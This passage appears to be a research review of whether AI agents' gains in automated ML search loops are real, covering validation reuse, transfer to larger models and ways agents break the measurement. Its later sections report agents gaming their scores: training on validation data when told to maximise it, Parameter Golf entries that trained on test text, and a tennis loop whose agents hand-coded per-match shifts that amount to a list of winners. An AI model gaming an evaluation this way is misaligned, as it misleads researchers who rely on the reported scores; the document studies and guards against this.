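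The experiment also tested an explanation for this. If a good strategy fits into a very short description, it can't contain much information about one validation set. Whenever the explorer set a new best score, another Claude agent condensed its strategy into at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, then received those tokens and the training data, but no validation data, explorer code or log. It matched the explorer at 38 of 41 such checkpoints.

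| Task | Validation examples | Matched from 32 tokens | Validation examples in the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 50,000 | 4 of 4 | 5,000 |
| Gene expression (synthetic) | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 1,000 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 | 200 |
| ImageNet images | 25,000 | 5 of 7 | 500 |
| Image generation | 5,000 | 5 of 5 | 5,000 |
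| Reward model for a chatbot | 5,000 | 4 of 4 | 5,000 |
| Language modelling | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 | 5 million tokens |

The language-modelling strategy differed from the defaults in about 30 ways, yet the reproducer matched its holdout performance using only a 16-token summary. The 8-token summary left out the batch size and two details of the architecture, and performance fell sharply. With an empty prompt, the reproducer only reached about the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the short summaries carried useful information.

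A match here means coming within 5 percent of the explorer's validation score. That standard is loose for language models, because Karpathy's whole overnight gain was under 3 percent. A script's gain of that size could come entirely from quirks of the validation text, and the script would still count as a match. For small gains, the holdout curves are therefore better evidence than the count of 38.

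The formal guarantee for short prompts is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token message could take so many forms that the half-width would be about 20 points at 5,000 examples. The guarantee covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues accept that the bound is loose, because real summaries use a tiny fraction of all possible strings. They treat the token limit as a practical measure of how simple a strategy is.

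### One bit per experiment

Bertran and colleagues then repeated the searches, but told the explorer only whether its latest model had beaten the best so far, not its score. On all eight datasets, with three runs each, these explorers matched or slightly exceeded the holdout performance of the ones that saw full scores, so the exact scores seem to have added almost nothing for these agents.

One-bit answers also leave far fewer histories to count. Suppose the experimenter allows at most $T$ queries. The first model always counts as an improvement, so by the $j$-th improvement the other $j-1$ can have fallen in

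$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

different sets of rounds. Splitting the error probability $\delta$ equally over at most $K$ improvements gives a half-width of

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_jK/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50 queries, 7 improvements, 5,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, there is one possible history at the first improvement, and the half-width is $\varepsilon_1 = \sqrt{\ln(280)/10{,}000}$, or 2.4 points. At the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible histories, but the half-width only doubles, to 4.7 points, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of histories. The experimenter has to fix the limits on queries and improvements before the search begins, since choosing them afterwards would invalidate the count of histories.

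A sharper inequality for accuracies far from 50 percent narrows the final CIFAR-10 model's interval to 2.5 points below its 94 percent score and 2.0 above. Across the five classification tasks, the holdout gaps were between 0.0 and 1.9 points, all inside their intervals. The intervals were narrow enough to show that the best models were better than the early ones, but too wide to confirm a gain from a typical single edit. Shrinking the 4.7-point margin to 0.1 would take about 11 million examples.

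*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* proposes a rule, REUSE, that applies the same counting to every accepted edit, or promotion. The only feedback to the proposing model is which candidate, if any, won each round. With eight candidates per round, five promotions before round 100 could have happened in about 2.3 trillion ways, and REUSE reserves part of its error budget for each. Even so, with 10,000 test cases and two models that disagree on 5 percent of them, it can reliably detect a true gain of about 2.2 points. In search loops on a tabular classification task, up to 20.7 percent of promotions under other rules were false, compared with none under REUSE. The 20.7 percent includes errors from selection and repeated testing, so the share due to adaptive reuse is unknown.

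### When the agent can read the validation data

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit, to check whether their test could detect it. They gave the explorer the validation examples and labels, and told it that its only objective was to maximise the validation score. They also shrank the validation set on five tasks (to 200 images on CIFAR-10), and two tasks had deliberately wrong labels.

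The agents readily overfitted to the validation set. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the holdout score. The agents had trained on the validation data, by mixing it into the training set or fine-tuning on it at the end.

Reproducers working from 128-token summaries couldn't match these scores. When a shortfall of more than 5 percent counted as a failure, the reproduction test correctly flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

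This result convincingly shows that the test catches one kind of overfitting, but that kind is easy to catch. A summary can't hold thousands of validation examples, and the reproducer had no access to them, so it couldn't overfit in the same way. Nobody has shown that the test catches the slower kind, in which an agent sees only scores and gradually fits the quirks of the validation sample. Bertran and colleagues' ordinary runs produced no overfitting of this kind, so they couldn't try the test on it.

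The false alarms would also matter more in normal use. If only 1 percent of checkpoints were overfitted, a test with this error rate would raise about nine false alarms for every real case. A holdout is simpler and more direct, so the reproduction test is most useful when there is no data left to set aside.

Both the test and the one-bit bound also assume that the agent knows nothing about the validation data beforehand. Most of the eight datasets are old and public, and Claude may have seen parts of them, or recipes earlier researchers tuned on them, in training. The explorers improved over many rounds, which suggests that they weren't just recalling an answer, but new datasets would provide stronger evidence.

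### Older benchmarks tell a similar story

Human researchers reused test sets for years before agents did, and Bertran and colleagues summarise two large studies from 2019 that checked whether this inflated scores. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet using the original procedures. Models were noticeably less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over, so adaptive overfitting was probably not the main cause of the drop. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the ranking of ImageNet models as remarkably consistent between the old and new images. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private leaderboards in over a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

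*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) proposed the explanation that Bertran and colleagues later tested with agents. It estimates overfitting from the length of the description needed to rebuild a model by an expert who knows the field but has seen no results that could have leaked from the test set. This is compatible with other explanations, such as that competing models often make similar predictions, which leaves fewer distinct models to overfit with, and that the attacks are harder on tasks with many classes.

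These studies mostly support the ranking of models. A search loop also relies mainly on ranking to decide which script to keep. However, the size of the reported gain can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

### Overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate these two problems. They use the term *meta-overfitting* for the difference between a selected configuration's test error and its validation error, which is the holdout gap. *Overtuning* compares the current selection with earlier ones:

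$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

Here $\lambda^*_t$ is the configuration with the lowest validation error after $t$ trials, and $\text{test}$ is its error on new data. Suppose three successive winners have validation losses of 0.990, 0.985 and 0.980, and holdout losses of 0.991, 0.984 and 0.986. The third has a holdout gap of 0.006, the difference between its two losses, but its overtuning is only 0.002, the difference between its holdout loss and the second winner's. Dividing 0.002 by 0.007, the largest improvement in holdout loss over the first winner, gives a relative overtuning of 29 percent.

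Schneider and colleagues reanalysed published searches over model settings, none of which involved language-model agents. About 60 percent of the searches that had found a real improvement of at least 0.001 showed no overtuning. In about 10 percent of these searches, the final choice was worse on new data than the starting configuration.

Most of the harm from overtuning occurred with small datasets and a single validation split. In the collection studied most closely, datasets had 500 to 5,000 examples, so a 20 percent split could contain as few as 100. Overtuning was rarer and milder with larger datasets and with repeated cross-validation, which averages over many splits. Three collections of neural-network experiments showed almost no overtuning. Log loss, which language models use, led to overtuning slightly more often than accuracy did, but the resulting drop in performance was roughly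 half as large.

Most of these searches tried settings at random and ignored earlier scores, so their overtuning came from selecting the best-scoring setting, not from adaptive reuse. Adapting to the scores did no clear harm in the comparison with Bayesian optimisers, which use earlier scores to choose the next trial. They overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by about a quarter less when they did.

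### Small or shifting validation sets in agent loops

Agents that search for Kaggle solutions had seemed to be an exception, because their test scores sometimes peaked early and then fell. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, reproduced the decline in a search loop where agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores. They then fixed one split for the whole search, hid its labels and scored every script outside the agents' control. After 72 hours, the agents ranked on average at the 76th percentile of the human leaderboards, compared with the 56th without these changes.

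Several things changed at once, so that difference can't be attributed to any one of them. In a more informative comparison, choosing the final script by the reused validation scores gave nearly the same test results as choosing it by a set the search had never used. Test performance also kept rising over the three days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent evaluation caused the earlier decline, with lucky splits and buggy scoring code misleading the search. They don't rule out true overfitting in longer runs.

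Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, found evidence on the other side with agents that write programs to play games. They let coding agents with fixed weights choose their own test games, and many agents kept returning to the same ones. In 65 of 91 sessions on one game, the agent's final check included no starting position that it hadn't tried before. When Huang and Xiao refreshed the test games partway through a session, the finished programs' win rate on unseen games was 12.4 percentage points higher. It improved in all nine completed pairs of sessions, though three other pairs were never completed. The sets of test games typically contained tens of games, so this fits with the overtuning results, in which reuse does the most harm when the validation set is small.

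Published reports make it hard to tell how common such problems are. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of studies on self-improving AI, found that 64 of the 90 studies with its stronger label didn't report scores in a form that would show a gap. Of the other 26, 22 had at least one gain that carried over only partly or not at all. But researchers may be more likely to report both scores when they differ, and some of these checks used different tasks, which is a harder test than a holdout. The separate blind datasets in *Beneath the Diff* (2026) are also a harder test than a holdout.

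### Trained policies

None of these guarantees extends easily to policy training. In the GPT-2 experiment of Si and colleagues, training used 8,704 rewards to update the policy's weights. Even if each reward had been a single bit, $2^{8{,}704}$ reward histories would be possible, and a half-width of 5 points would require about 1.2 million independent validation examples. The actual rewards were decimal numbers, which allow far more histories.

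The inequality also needs a loss with an upper limit, and cross-entropy has none, because a model can assign a correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. One fix is to mix 1 percent of a uniform distribution into the model's predictions. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this caps the loss at 15.4 nats and raises it by at most 0.01. The half-width would then be about 0.006 bits per byte for a search loop the size of Karpathy's, with 126 one-bit answers, 23 improvements and 21 million validation tokens. That is much smaller than the session's total gain of 0.028, but five times the average accepted gain. The real uncertainty would be larger, because the estimate assumes that tokens are independent, and tokens from the same document are not.

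Trained policies don't necessarily overfit, even without a guarantee. Si and colleagues' policy settled on two familiar ideas, each of which fits into 32 tokens, and the model that turned them into code had much the same role as the reproducer. Such proposals could have carried little information about the validation text, although a policy that writes code directly could choose exact constants and seeds. The cap on the bonus in Tian and Yang's reward also limits the incentive to fit the validation text.

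Inflated scores are more likely on Si and colleagues' maths task. Their policy received 10,240 rewards from what appears to be a set of only 500 questions, and each reward was the highest accuracy reached at any point during a run.

No one seems to have published a measurement of the holdout gap for a trained policy. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their ideas generalise. Yang and colleagues used the grader's score as both the reward and the final result, so a gap can't be measured from their results. Zhou and colleagues' tests on new competitions don't show whether the scores on the training tasks were inflated.

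Measuring the gap would take little extra compute. The evaluator could split the validation data in half, use one half for the reward, and record every model's score on the other half without showing that score to the policy. If the difference between the two scores grew from the first epoch to the last, the policy would be fitting the half used for the reward.

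## Do the gains hold on other data and larger models?

The gains hold only in part. In the most detailed test so far, 38 to 49 percent of a search loop's gains appeared on different text and tasks. Autoresearch edits found on a small model cut the training time of a larger one by 11 percent, but studies of human-designed training methods show that some gains fade as models grow, while others increase. The agents in this section all had fixed weights, and nobody seems to have run these tests on edits made by a trained policy.

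### Gains outside the loop

In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of autoresearch on four tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the edits, each experiment had five minutes on one A100 GPU, and each search lasted 300 iterations. The in-loop metric decided which edits to keep. The audit metric tested a related ability on different data, and the agent never saw it. A *blind* evaluation took place once, after the search ended, so its results could not influence the search.

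| Task | In-loop metric | Audit metric | Blind evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a 124-million-parameter model | loss on OpenWebText | LAMBADA passages, C4 web text | WikiText articles |
| Instruction tuning | win rate on 500 Alpaca prompts | MMLU exam questions, IFEval instructions | win rate on 500 Dolly prompts |
| Maths fine-tuning | GSM8K word problems | ARC-Easy science questions, MATH-500 | SVAMP word problems |
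| Prompt writing | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |

With the ordinary loop, 41 percent of the in-loop gain carried over to the audit metric on pretraining, 46 percent on instructions, 38 percent on maths and 49 percent on prompts.

These shares are easier to judge when multiplied by the gains and compared with the study's control, a loop that picked edits at random from a fixed list of 200 that Claude had written at the start. The control never used earlier results to generate new edits.

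| Task | In-loop gain, ordinary loop | In-loop gain, random edits | Carried over, ordinary loop | Carried over, random edits | Ordinary loop's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (nats per token) | 0.142 | 0.073 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 2% |
| Instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.09 | 3.32 | 23% |
| Maths (points) | 11.7 | 5.6 | 4.45 | 4.14 | 7% |
| Prompts (points) | 9.4 | 5.0 | 4.61 | 3.95 | 17% |

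Letting the agent learn from its results roughly doubled the in-loop gain but increased the gain that carried over by only 2 to 23 percent. On pretraining, the ordinary loop gained an extra 0.069 nats in the loop but only 0.001 on the audit texts. Even the larger leads are uncertain, because most configurations had only three runs and the random control varied a lot from run to run.

So a researcher who cared only about performance on other text could have skipped the adaptive search on the pretraining task and drawn edits from the list. Claude wrote the list too, so the agent's ideas still had value. The result suggests that the first ideas contained most of the improvement that transfers, and that the later ones mostly improved the in-loop metric.

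### Different code, same kind of change

The text of the edits showed no early sign of this. The average difference between recently accepted edits, counted in characters, stayed almost constant over the search. He and colleagues also grouped the edits by one-sentence descriptions of their purpose, and the number of active groups fell by 50 to 70 percent.

They also sorted the edits into nine kinds, such as changes to the optimiser, the architecture or the data. On the instruction task, the entropy of the distribution across these kinds fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats, which is like going from about six equally common kinds to about three.

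By iteration 200 of the pretraining task, 74 percent of accepted edits changed the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's settings. One search raised the warm-up period from 200 to 240 steps at iteration 257, then lowered it to 220 at iteration 289. Many of these small adjustments improved the validation loss but not the loss on the audit texts.

When the reward trains a policy, mode collapse can come from changes to the weights. Here the weights never changed, so He and colleagues propose three other causes: Claude already tends to suggest tuning edits, the acceptance rule favours changes with small, reliable gains over ambitious ones that often fail, and the accepted edits appear in the next prompt, where they make similar edits more likely.

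This account explains why raising the model's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 barely helped, since more random wording still describes the same kinds of change. But it also predicted that favouring rare kinds of edit would preserve more variety than rejecting near-duplicates, and in the experiments rejecting near-duplicates preserved more.

A search might also narrow harmlessly, because it has already found the large improvements and only small ones remain. The best evidence against this explanation is that a more varied search found almost the same in-loop gain, and far more of that gain carried over.

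### Making the loop look elsewhere

That search used the paper's remedy, *diversity-aware proposal sampling*, which adds three rules:

1. **Favour rare kinds of edit.** Claude proposes eight edits at once, and a keyword-based program sorts them by kind. The loop picks one at random, giving each edit a weight of $1/p$, where $p$ is its kind's share of the last 20 accepted edits.
2. **Reject near-duplicates.** Before picking, the loop drops any edit whose description is too close in meaning to one of the last 200 it accepted.
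3. **Revert when the gains diverge.** Every ten iterations, the loop compares the in-loop gain with the audit gain. If the gap is above a threshold, it restores the last script that was below the threshold and gives the agent a standard notice with no audit scores in it.

Suppose Claude proposes seven scheduling edits and one architecture edit, when half of the recent accepted edits were about scheduling and 5 percent were about architecture. Each scheduling edit gets a weight of 2 and the architecture edit gets 20. The architecture edit's chance of being picked rises from 1 in 8 to 20 in 34, or 59 percent. As written, the formula gives infinite weight to any kind of edit missing from the last 20, so working code needs a minimum value for $p$.

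The ablation averages the share carried over across the four tasks:

| Loop | Uses the audit metric? | Share on audit | Share on blind evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Rules 1 and 2 | no | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Rule 3 | yes | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| All three rules | yes | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Rule 1 alone reached 0.58 on the audit metric, and rule 2 alone reached 0.61. The full remedy reduced the in-loop gain by less than 2 percent. Its carried-over gain was about twice that of random edits on every task (0.108 nats on pretraining), so learning from results did help under these rules.

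The blind column matters because rule 3 selects scripts partly on the audit metric, which could inflate the audit score. Every loop in the table scored 0.03 to 0.05 lower on the blind evaluation than on the audit, including those that never used the audit metric, so the rule doesn't seem to have caused much inflation. Rules 1 and 2 achieved most of the improvement without audit data, so they are useful to a researcher with only one validation set.

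In one 1,000-iteration run of each method on the instruction task, 31 percent of the gain carried over with the ordinary loop and 74 percent with the remedy. The ordinary loop's share was lower than at 300 iterations, but the extra 700 iterations did not necessarily do harm. The carried-over gain would still have grown if the in-loop gain had risen from 8.9 points to more than 13.2.

### Overfitting or poor transfer?

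These results look hard to square with the finding of Bertran and colleagues that validation and holdout scores stay close in this kind of loop. But the two studies measured different things. If $g$ is the gain on each dataset, the shortfall on the audit metric splits into two parts:

$$g_{\text{in-loop}} - g_{\text{audit}} = (g_{\text{in-loop}} - g_{\text{holdout}}) + (g_{\text{holdout}} - g_{\text{audit}})$$

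Gains can shrink on other data because the script overfits one sample or because its improvements don't transfer to different data. Bertran and colleagues measured the overfitting, while He and colleagues measured only the total loss from both. A script can score equally well on two samples of OpenWebText and still lose most of its advantage on C4.

On the instruction task, the first part may not be small, because the validation set had only 500 prompts. Luck in picking the best score can't explain much of the shortfall, since the random control also picked the best of many scores and lost only 0.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the ordinary loop. Adaptive reuse of the 500 prompts could still explain much of it.

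The pretraining result is more surprising. The loss on C4 fell by only 0.057 nats, against 0.142 in the loop. OpenWebText and C4 are both general web text, so one would expect a training method that predicts one better to do the same for the other. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that a model's abilities depend only on its pretraining loss as long as the training data stay the same. The agent could change how the script handled data, which may account for some of the difference. Scoring the final scripts on unused OpenWebText would show how much of the difference was due to overfitting.

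#### Are the audit tasks fair?

An audit is unfair if a real improvement wouldn't raise its score. Someone who fine-tunes a model on word problems may not care whether it also gets better at school science. The choice of units can also mislead. In the maths task, accuracy rose from 31.2 to 42.9 percent on GSM8K and from 10.4 to 14.8 percent on the harder MATH-500. The MATH-500 gain was only 38 percent as large as the GSM8K gain in percentage points, but it was larger in relative terms, at 42 percent compared with 37.5 percent.

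Gains from methods designed by humans can also fail to carry over to other data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found a gap of 8.9 points on GSM8K between methods that train on the model's own fresh answers and methods that use a fixed set of answers. On MATH the gap was under 0.5 points, so a smaller share of it carried over than of the gain from the agent's loop.

He and colleagues tested their audits on edits whose value they already knew. Twelve published improvements, such as better position encodings, kept 93 percent of their gains on average and never less than 82 percent. Eight edits designed to help only the in-loop metric, such as answer formats tuned to the development questions, kept 11 percent. This is good support for the pretraining audit, because it included both kinds of edit. But the instruction and prompt tasks had no known-good edits, and the maths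 task had no deliberately bad ones.

Two of the blind evaluations are closer to what the loop was meant to improve. SVAMP has simple word problems like GSM8K's, and the Dolly test uses the same win-rate judging as the in-loop metric. The ordinary loop still carried over only 35 percent of its gain to SVAMP and 42 percent to Dolly, so an odd choice of audit tasks doesn't fully explain the weak transfer. The percentages depend on the benchmarks and units, but the remedy had an advantage over the ordinary loop on all eight audit benchmarks and all four blind ones.

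Smaller studies of search loops have had mixed results. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) reports 41 changes that an agent found while designing models for molecules, proteins and ordinary text, all of which transferred between those domains. The models had about 8.6 million parameters and trained for five minutes. The count doesn't measure how much of each gain survived the transfer.

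In a case from *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), an agent searching for a formula found, within eight minutes, one that explained 96 percent of the variance in its development data but 59 percent in hidden data outside the development data's range. Further optimisation on the development data then led the agent away from the formula that would have done best on the hidden data.

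### From 12 layers to 24

The best-known test on a larger model comes from Karpathy's *nanochat*, the project on which autoresearch is based. Its *Leaderboard* ranks training runs by "time to GPT-2", the time eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats the 2019 GPT-2 on CORE, an average score across 22 tasks. In March 2026, a private version of autoresearch ran on a 12-layer model. Karpathy applied the changes it found, about 20 according to Fortune (2026), to a 24-layer model, and the record fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

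Most of the saving came from training on less data. The new run used 8.7 training tokens per parameter instead of 9.5, a cut of 8.4 percent, and still reached a slightly lower validation loss (0.7181 bits per byte compared with 0.7185). If the edits left the number of parameters unchanged, the remaining saving came from processing each token about 3 percent faster.

The edits also improved scores on CORE, a test that the loop hadn't selected on. The average rose from 0.257 over seven runs of the old script to 0.269 over five runs of the new one. CORE is noisy, and three of the seven old runs scored below GPT-2's 0.2565, but the increase is nearly four standard errors if the new runs varied as much as the old ones.

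The gains held when both the scale and the metric changed, which is better than the results of He and colleagues would suggest. However, Karpathy reported only the combined effect of the 20 edits, so some of them may have done nothing at 24 layers, or slight harm. The saving at 12 layers isn't available in the same units, so we can't calculate the share that carried over and compare it with the 38 to 49 percent. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists the nanochat speed-ups among its anecdotal evidence.

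Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. For that round, he told the agent to take ideas from code in the human GPT-2 speed contest. That saving is therefore weaker evidence that the agent can discover improvements itself, though the agent still had to work out which ideas helped.

Not every setting tuned on the small model works on the large one. An earlier nanochat record used a batch of half a million tokens, which Karpathy had tuned at 12 layers. A 26-layer model trained better with a million, and doubling the batch helped cut the record from 2.91 hours to 2.76. Results at 12 layers gave no reason to make that change. nanochat now calculates the batch size from the depth.

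*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that carried its old settings over to a larger model and rechecked its findings only after a human told it to. On a 5.8-million-parameter image classifier, the agent found that mixup, which trains on blends of two images, reduced accuracy by 0.68 points. On a 22-million-parameter model, mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The second model also had to separate 100 classes instead of 10, which may matter more than its size.

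### Why some gains fade with scale

Research on human-designed training methods gives a wider view of what to expect, although no agent proposed these changes. The studies often measure a *speed-up*, the factor by which a method reduces the compute or data needed to reach a given loss. This is a better guide than the loss itself. Suppose the loss falls with compute $C$ as

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

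where $E$ is the part that no amount of training removes. A method with a constant speed-up of $k$ lowers the loss by $A\,C^{-\alpha}(1 - k^{-\alpha})$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $k = 1.4$, that is 0.033 nats when the removable part of the loss is 1 nat, and only 0.017 nats when it is 0.5. The gain in loss halves, but the method still saves the same share of the compute.

Speed-ups can also shrink as models get larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW, the usual choice. The best of them, including Muon, update each weight matrix as a whole rather than each number separately. They trained models with 0.1 billion parameters up to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. Many claims of a twofold speed-up came from comparisons with a poorly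 tuned AdamW, since changing only the learning rate in one widely copied AdamW recipe doubled its speed.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that such optimisers kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted the learning rate to the model's size. For wider models, they also proportionally reduced weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Without the right adjustments, the speed-up quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues had tuned their smaller models carefully and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion parameters, so imperfect settings may explain part of the decline. Their 1.1 figure also comes from much longer training, which could have contributed.

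*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) shows how poor tuning can exaggerate a gain and reverse its apparent trend. The method under test weakens Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls. When the old and new versions used the same settings, the new one was better by 0.035 bits per byte. After Xin tuned each version separately, the difference fell to 0.0026 and the speed-up fell from 1.52 to 1.03.

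| Active parameters | Gain with shared settings | Gain after tuning both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

The table uses a simpler tuning procedure, so its first tuned gain is slightly higher than 0.0026. With shared settings, the method seems to help less as models get larger. After tuning, its advantage is small but real and grows with model size, though the two larger sizes had only one run per setting.

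An agent that edits one thing at a time can easily make the same mistake. If it adds a new method to a badly tuned script, the gain attributed to the method includes any improvement that better tuning of the old script would also have achieved. The 0.035 in Xin's untuned comparison exceeds the whole gain from Karpathy's longer H100 session. Tuning the baseline first would reduce the problem, but Xin also found that settings extrapolated from the two smaller models made the largest one up to 0.002 bits per byte worse.

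Many ordinary improvements seem to keep their value as models grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed several standard features from modern Transformers and found that the loss in efficiency was about the same across model sizes up to 29 million parameters. However, the advantage of Transformers over older recurrent networks grew with scale. They also found that improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency over the recurrent network, but the combined changes gave a 7.9-fold increase.

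Results at larger sizes are mixed. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) concludes that most architecture changes do not transfer to models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a variant of Muon kept a speed-up of 20 to 30 percent at 1.2 billion parameters, and that the advantage grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, the variant's loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's in a single comparison with hand-chosen settings.

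*Small-Scale Experiments* suggests that the tuning edits that fill the later part of a search will help larger models less, because those models are far less sensitive to their settings. A search on small models can also reject changes that would help large ones. The architecture change in *Review Residuals* (2026) made a 60-million-parameter model worse, so Autoresearch would have reverted it after five minutes, but the same change lowered the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model by about 0.016 nats. The result at 1 billion parameters was just short of statistical significance, though a smaller gain at 590 million was significant.

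More small experiments can't show which edits are of this kind. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that only runs at a larger scale can show whether a small-scale result carries over. For a loop that keeps about 20 edits, one could train the larger model once with all of them and then once with each edit removed in turn, for about 21 runs. At nanochat's 1.80 hours per run, that would take about 38 hours on eight H100s, not counting repeats to average out the noise.

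## How can an agent lower the score without building a better model?

An agent can lower the score by breaking the measurement. Most of the gains described so far, including those that faded on other data, came from models that predicted the validation text better. A fall in bits per byte shows better prediction only if six conditions hold.

| Condition | Why the score falls if it fails | Safeguard |
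|---|---|---|
| The model has not trained on the validation text | It has already learned the answers | Hide the text from the agent, or score it before any training on it |
| The model cannot see future tokens | Its prediction depends on the token it is predicting | Feed it one token at a time |
| Its probabilities sum to one | The correct token gets more probability than there is to share | Check the sum before revealing the token |
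| The byte count is right | The same loss is divided by too many bytes | Count the original text's bytes in frozen code |
| The log holds the number that the evaluator computed | The reward comes from some other number | Compute and record the score outside the agent's code |
| The clock covers all the training | The model gets extra training for free | Time the whole process from outside |

All six can fail without anyone intending it. Most documented cases come from agents with fixed weights, working in search loops or contests.

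### The Parameter Golf contest

The largest public record of such failures comes from Parameter Golf, OpenAI's contest for very small language models, which ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026 according to OpenAI's terms. Contestants had to minimise bits per byte on a fixed set of web text, with ten minutes of training on eight H100s and a limit of 16 MB for the model and its code together. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 entries from over 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using coding agents. People and their agents kept building on the best entries, so the contest worked like a very large search loop, but its score was not used to train the agents.

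*Parameter Golf*, a blogger's history of the contest, reports that the winner scored 1.0565, 14 percent below the baseline of 1.2244. OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026), the list of open entries on 27 March, includes claims of much lower scores, such as 0.0881 and 0.00000035. At 0.00000035 bits per byte, 100 million bytes of text would fit into 35 bits, about the space of four letters.

The contest started without complete rules on what counted as a valid score, and participants worked out four of them in a public discussion while it was running. Under these rules, a token's probability may depend only on earlier tokens, the probabilities must sum to one, a model must score text before training on it, and each token gets only one score.

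### Training on the validation text

When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data, the agents trained on it. Training on validation data was tempting in Parameter Golf because evaluation had its own ten-minute budget, which contestants could use to keep updating the model, a method called *test-time training*. The rules allowed a model to learn from text it had already been scored on.

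Suppose a document mentions an unusual surname three times. Before training on the name, the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, which adds about 10 bits to the score. After training, the probability is one half, which adds 1 bit. Scoring each mention before training on it gives a total of about 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 bits. Training on the document first lowers the total to 3 bits, even though the model could not have predicted the name without seeing it.

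One entry, pull request 642 on the contest's GitHub page, trained on each document and scored it again several times, counting only the last round. This cut the score from 1.1264 to 0.8186. An organiser closed the entry, calling the method "equivalent to training on test". OpenAI accepted, and later praised, another entry that scored each stretch of text once before adapting to it.

Some cases were harder to settle. In one, ndokutovich (2026) submitted a model that had trained on the validation text after its main training but before its weights were compressed. It scored 1.0600. ndokutovich withdrew the entry after another participant objected, but reopened it on 10 April after someone else submitted the same method. The defence was that the weights no longer changed once evaluation began, so a rule about updating during evaluation did not apply. This argument is weak because a frozen model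 that has already trained on the answers has the same unfair advantage as one that trains on them during the test.

The most instructive leak of validation data into training was accidental. Near the end of the contest, a group of entries beat the record of 1.0576, with scores as low as 1.043. They used a copied data-preparation script that set aside only the first 10,000 documents for validation, but the official validation set was the first 50,000, so the other 40,000 went into the training data. Most of the people who submitted these entries didn't know about the fault. One of them had found and fixed it eight days earlier, but it returned the same day, and the entry that scored 1.043 was theirs.

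Having 80 percent of the validation documents in the training data lowered the score by only 0.011 to 0.015. A model this small, trained for ten minutes, probably can't memorise many web pages. But the winning entry beat the restored record by only 0.0011, so the leak lowered the score ten times as much as the improvement that decided the contest.

### A tennis loop that wrote in the answers

An agent can also move validation answers into its code without training on them. *How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation* (Oak, 2026) describes a search loop in which agents with fixed weights edited a model that predicted tennis matches. The model was trained on about 245,000 past matches, and the loop kept edits that improved the model's predictions on 942 later ones. The score was ROC-AUC, roughly the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss.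 Higher is better, and guessing gives 0.5.

The first 11 iterations raised the score from 0.7454 to 0.7609 with sensible changes, such as separate settings for the men's and women's tours. Progress then stalled, and the agents began adding small specialist models for particular kinds of match. At iteration 22 they added specialists for single tournaments, such as Delray Beach. By iteration 30 they were shifting the finished predictions by hand. One rule raised the log-odds for the round of 32 in Adelaide by 2.0, which affected perhaps two matches. By iteration 33 there were 122 such shifts, about one for every eight matches, and the score had reached 0.8523.

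Each shift affects so few matches that the score shows whether the shift went the right way. The agent keeps the shifts that lower the score, and these amount to a partial list of who won.

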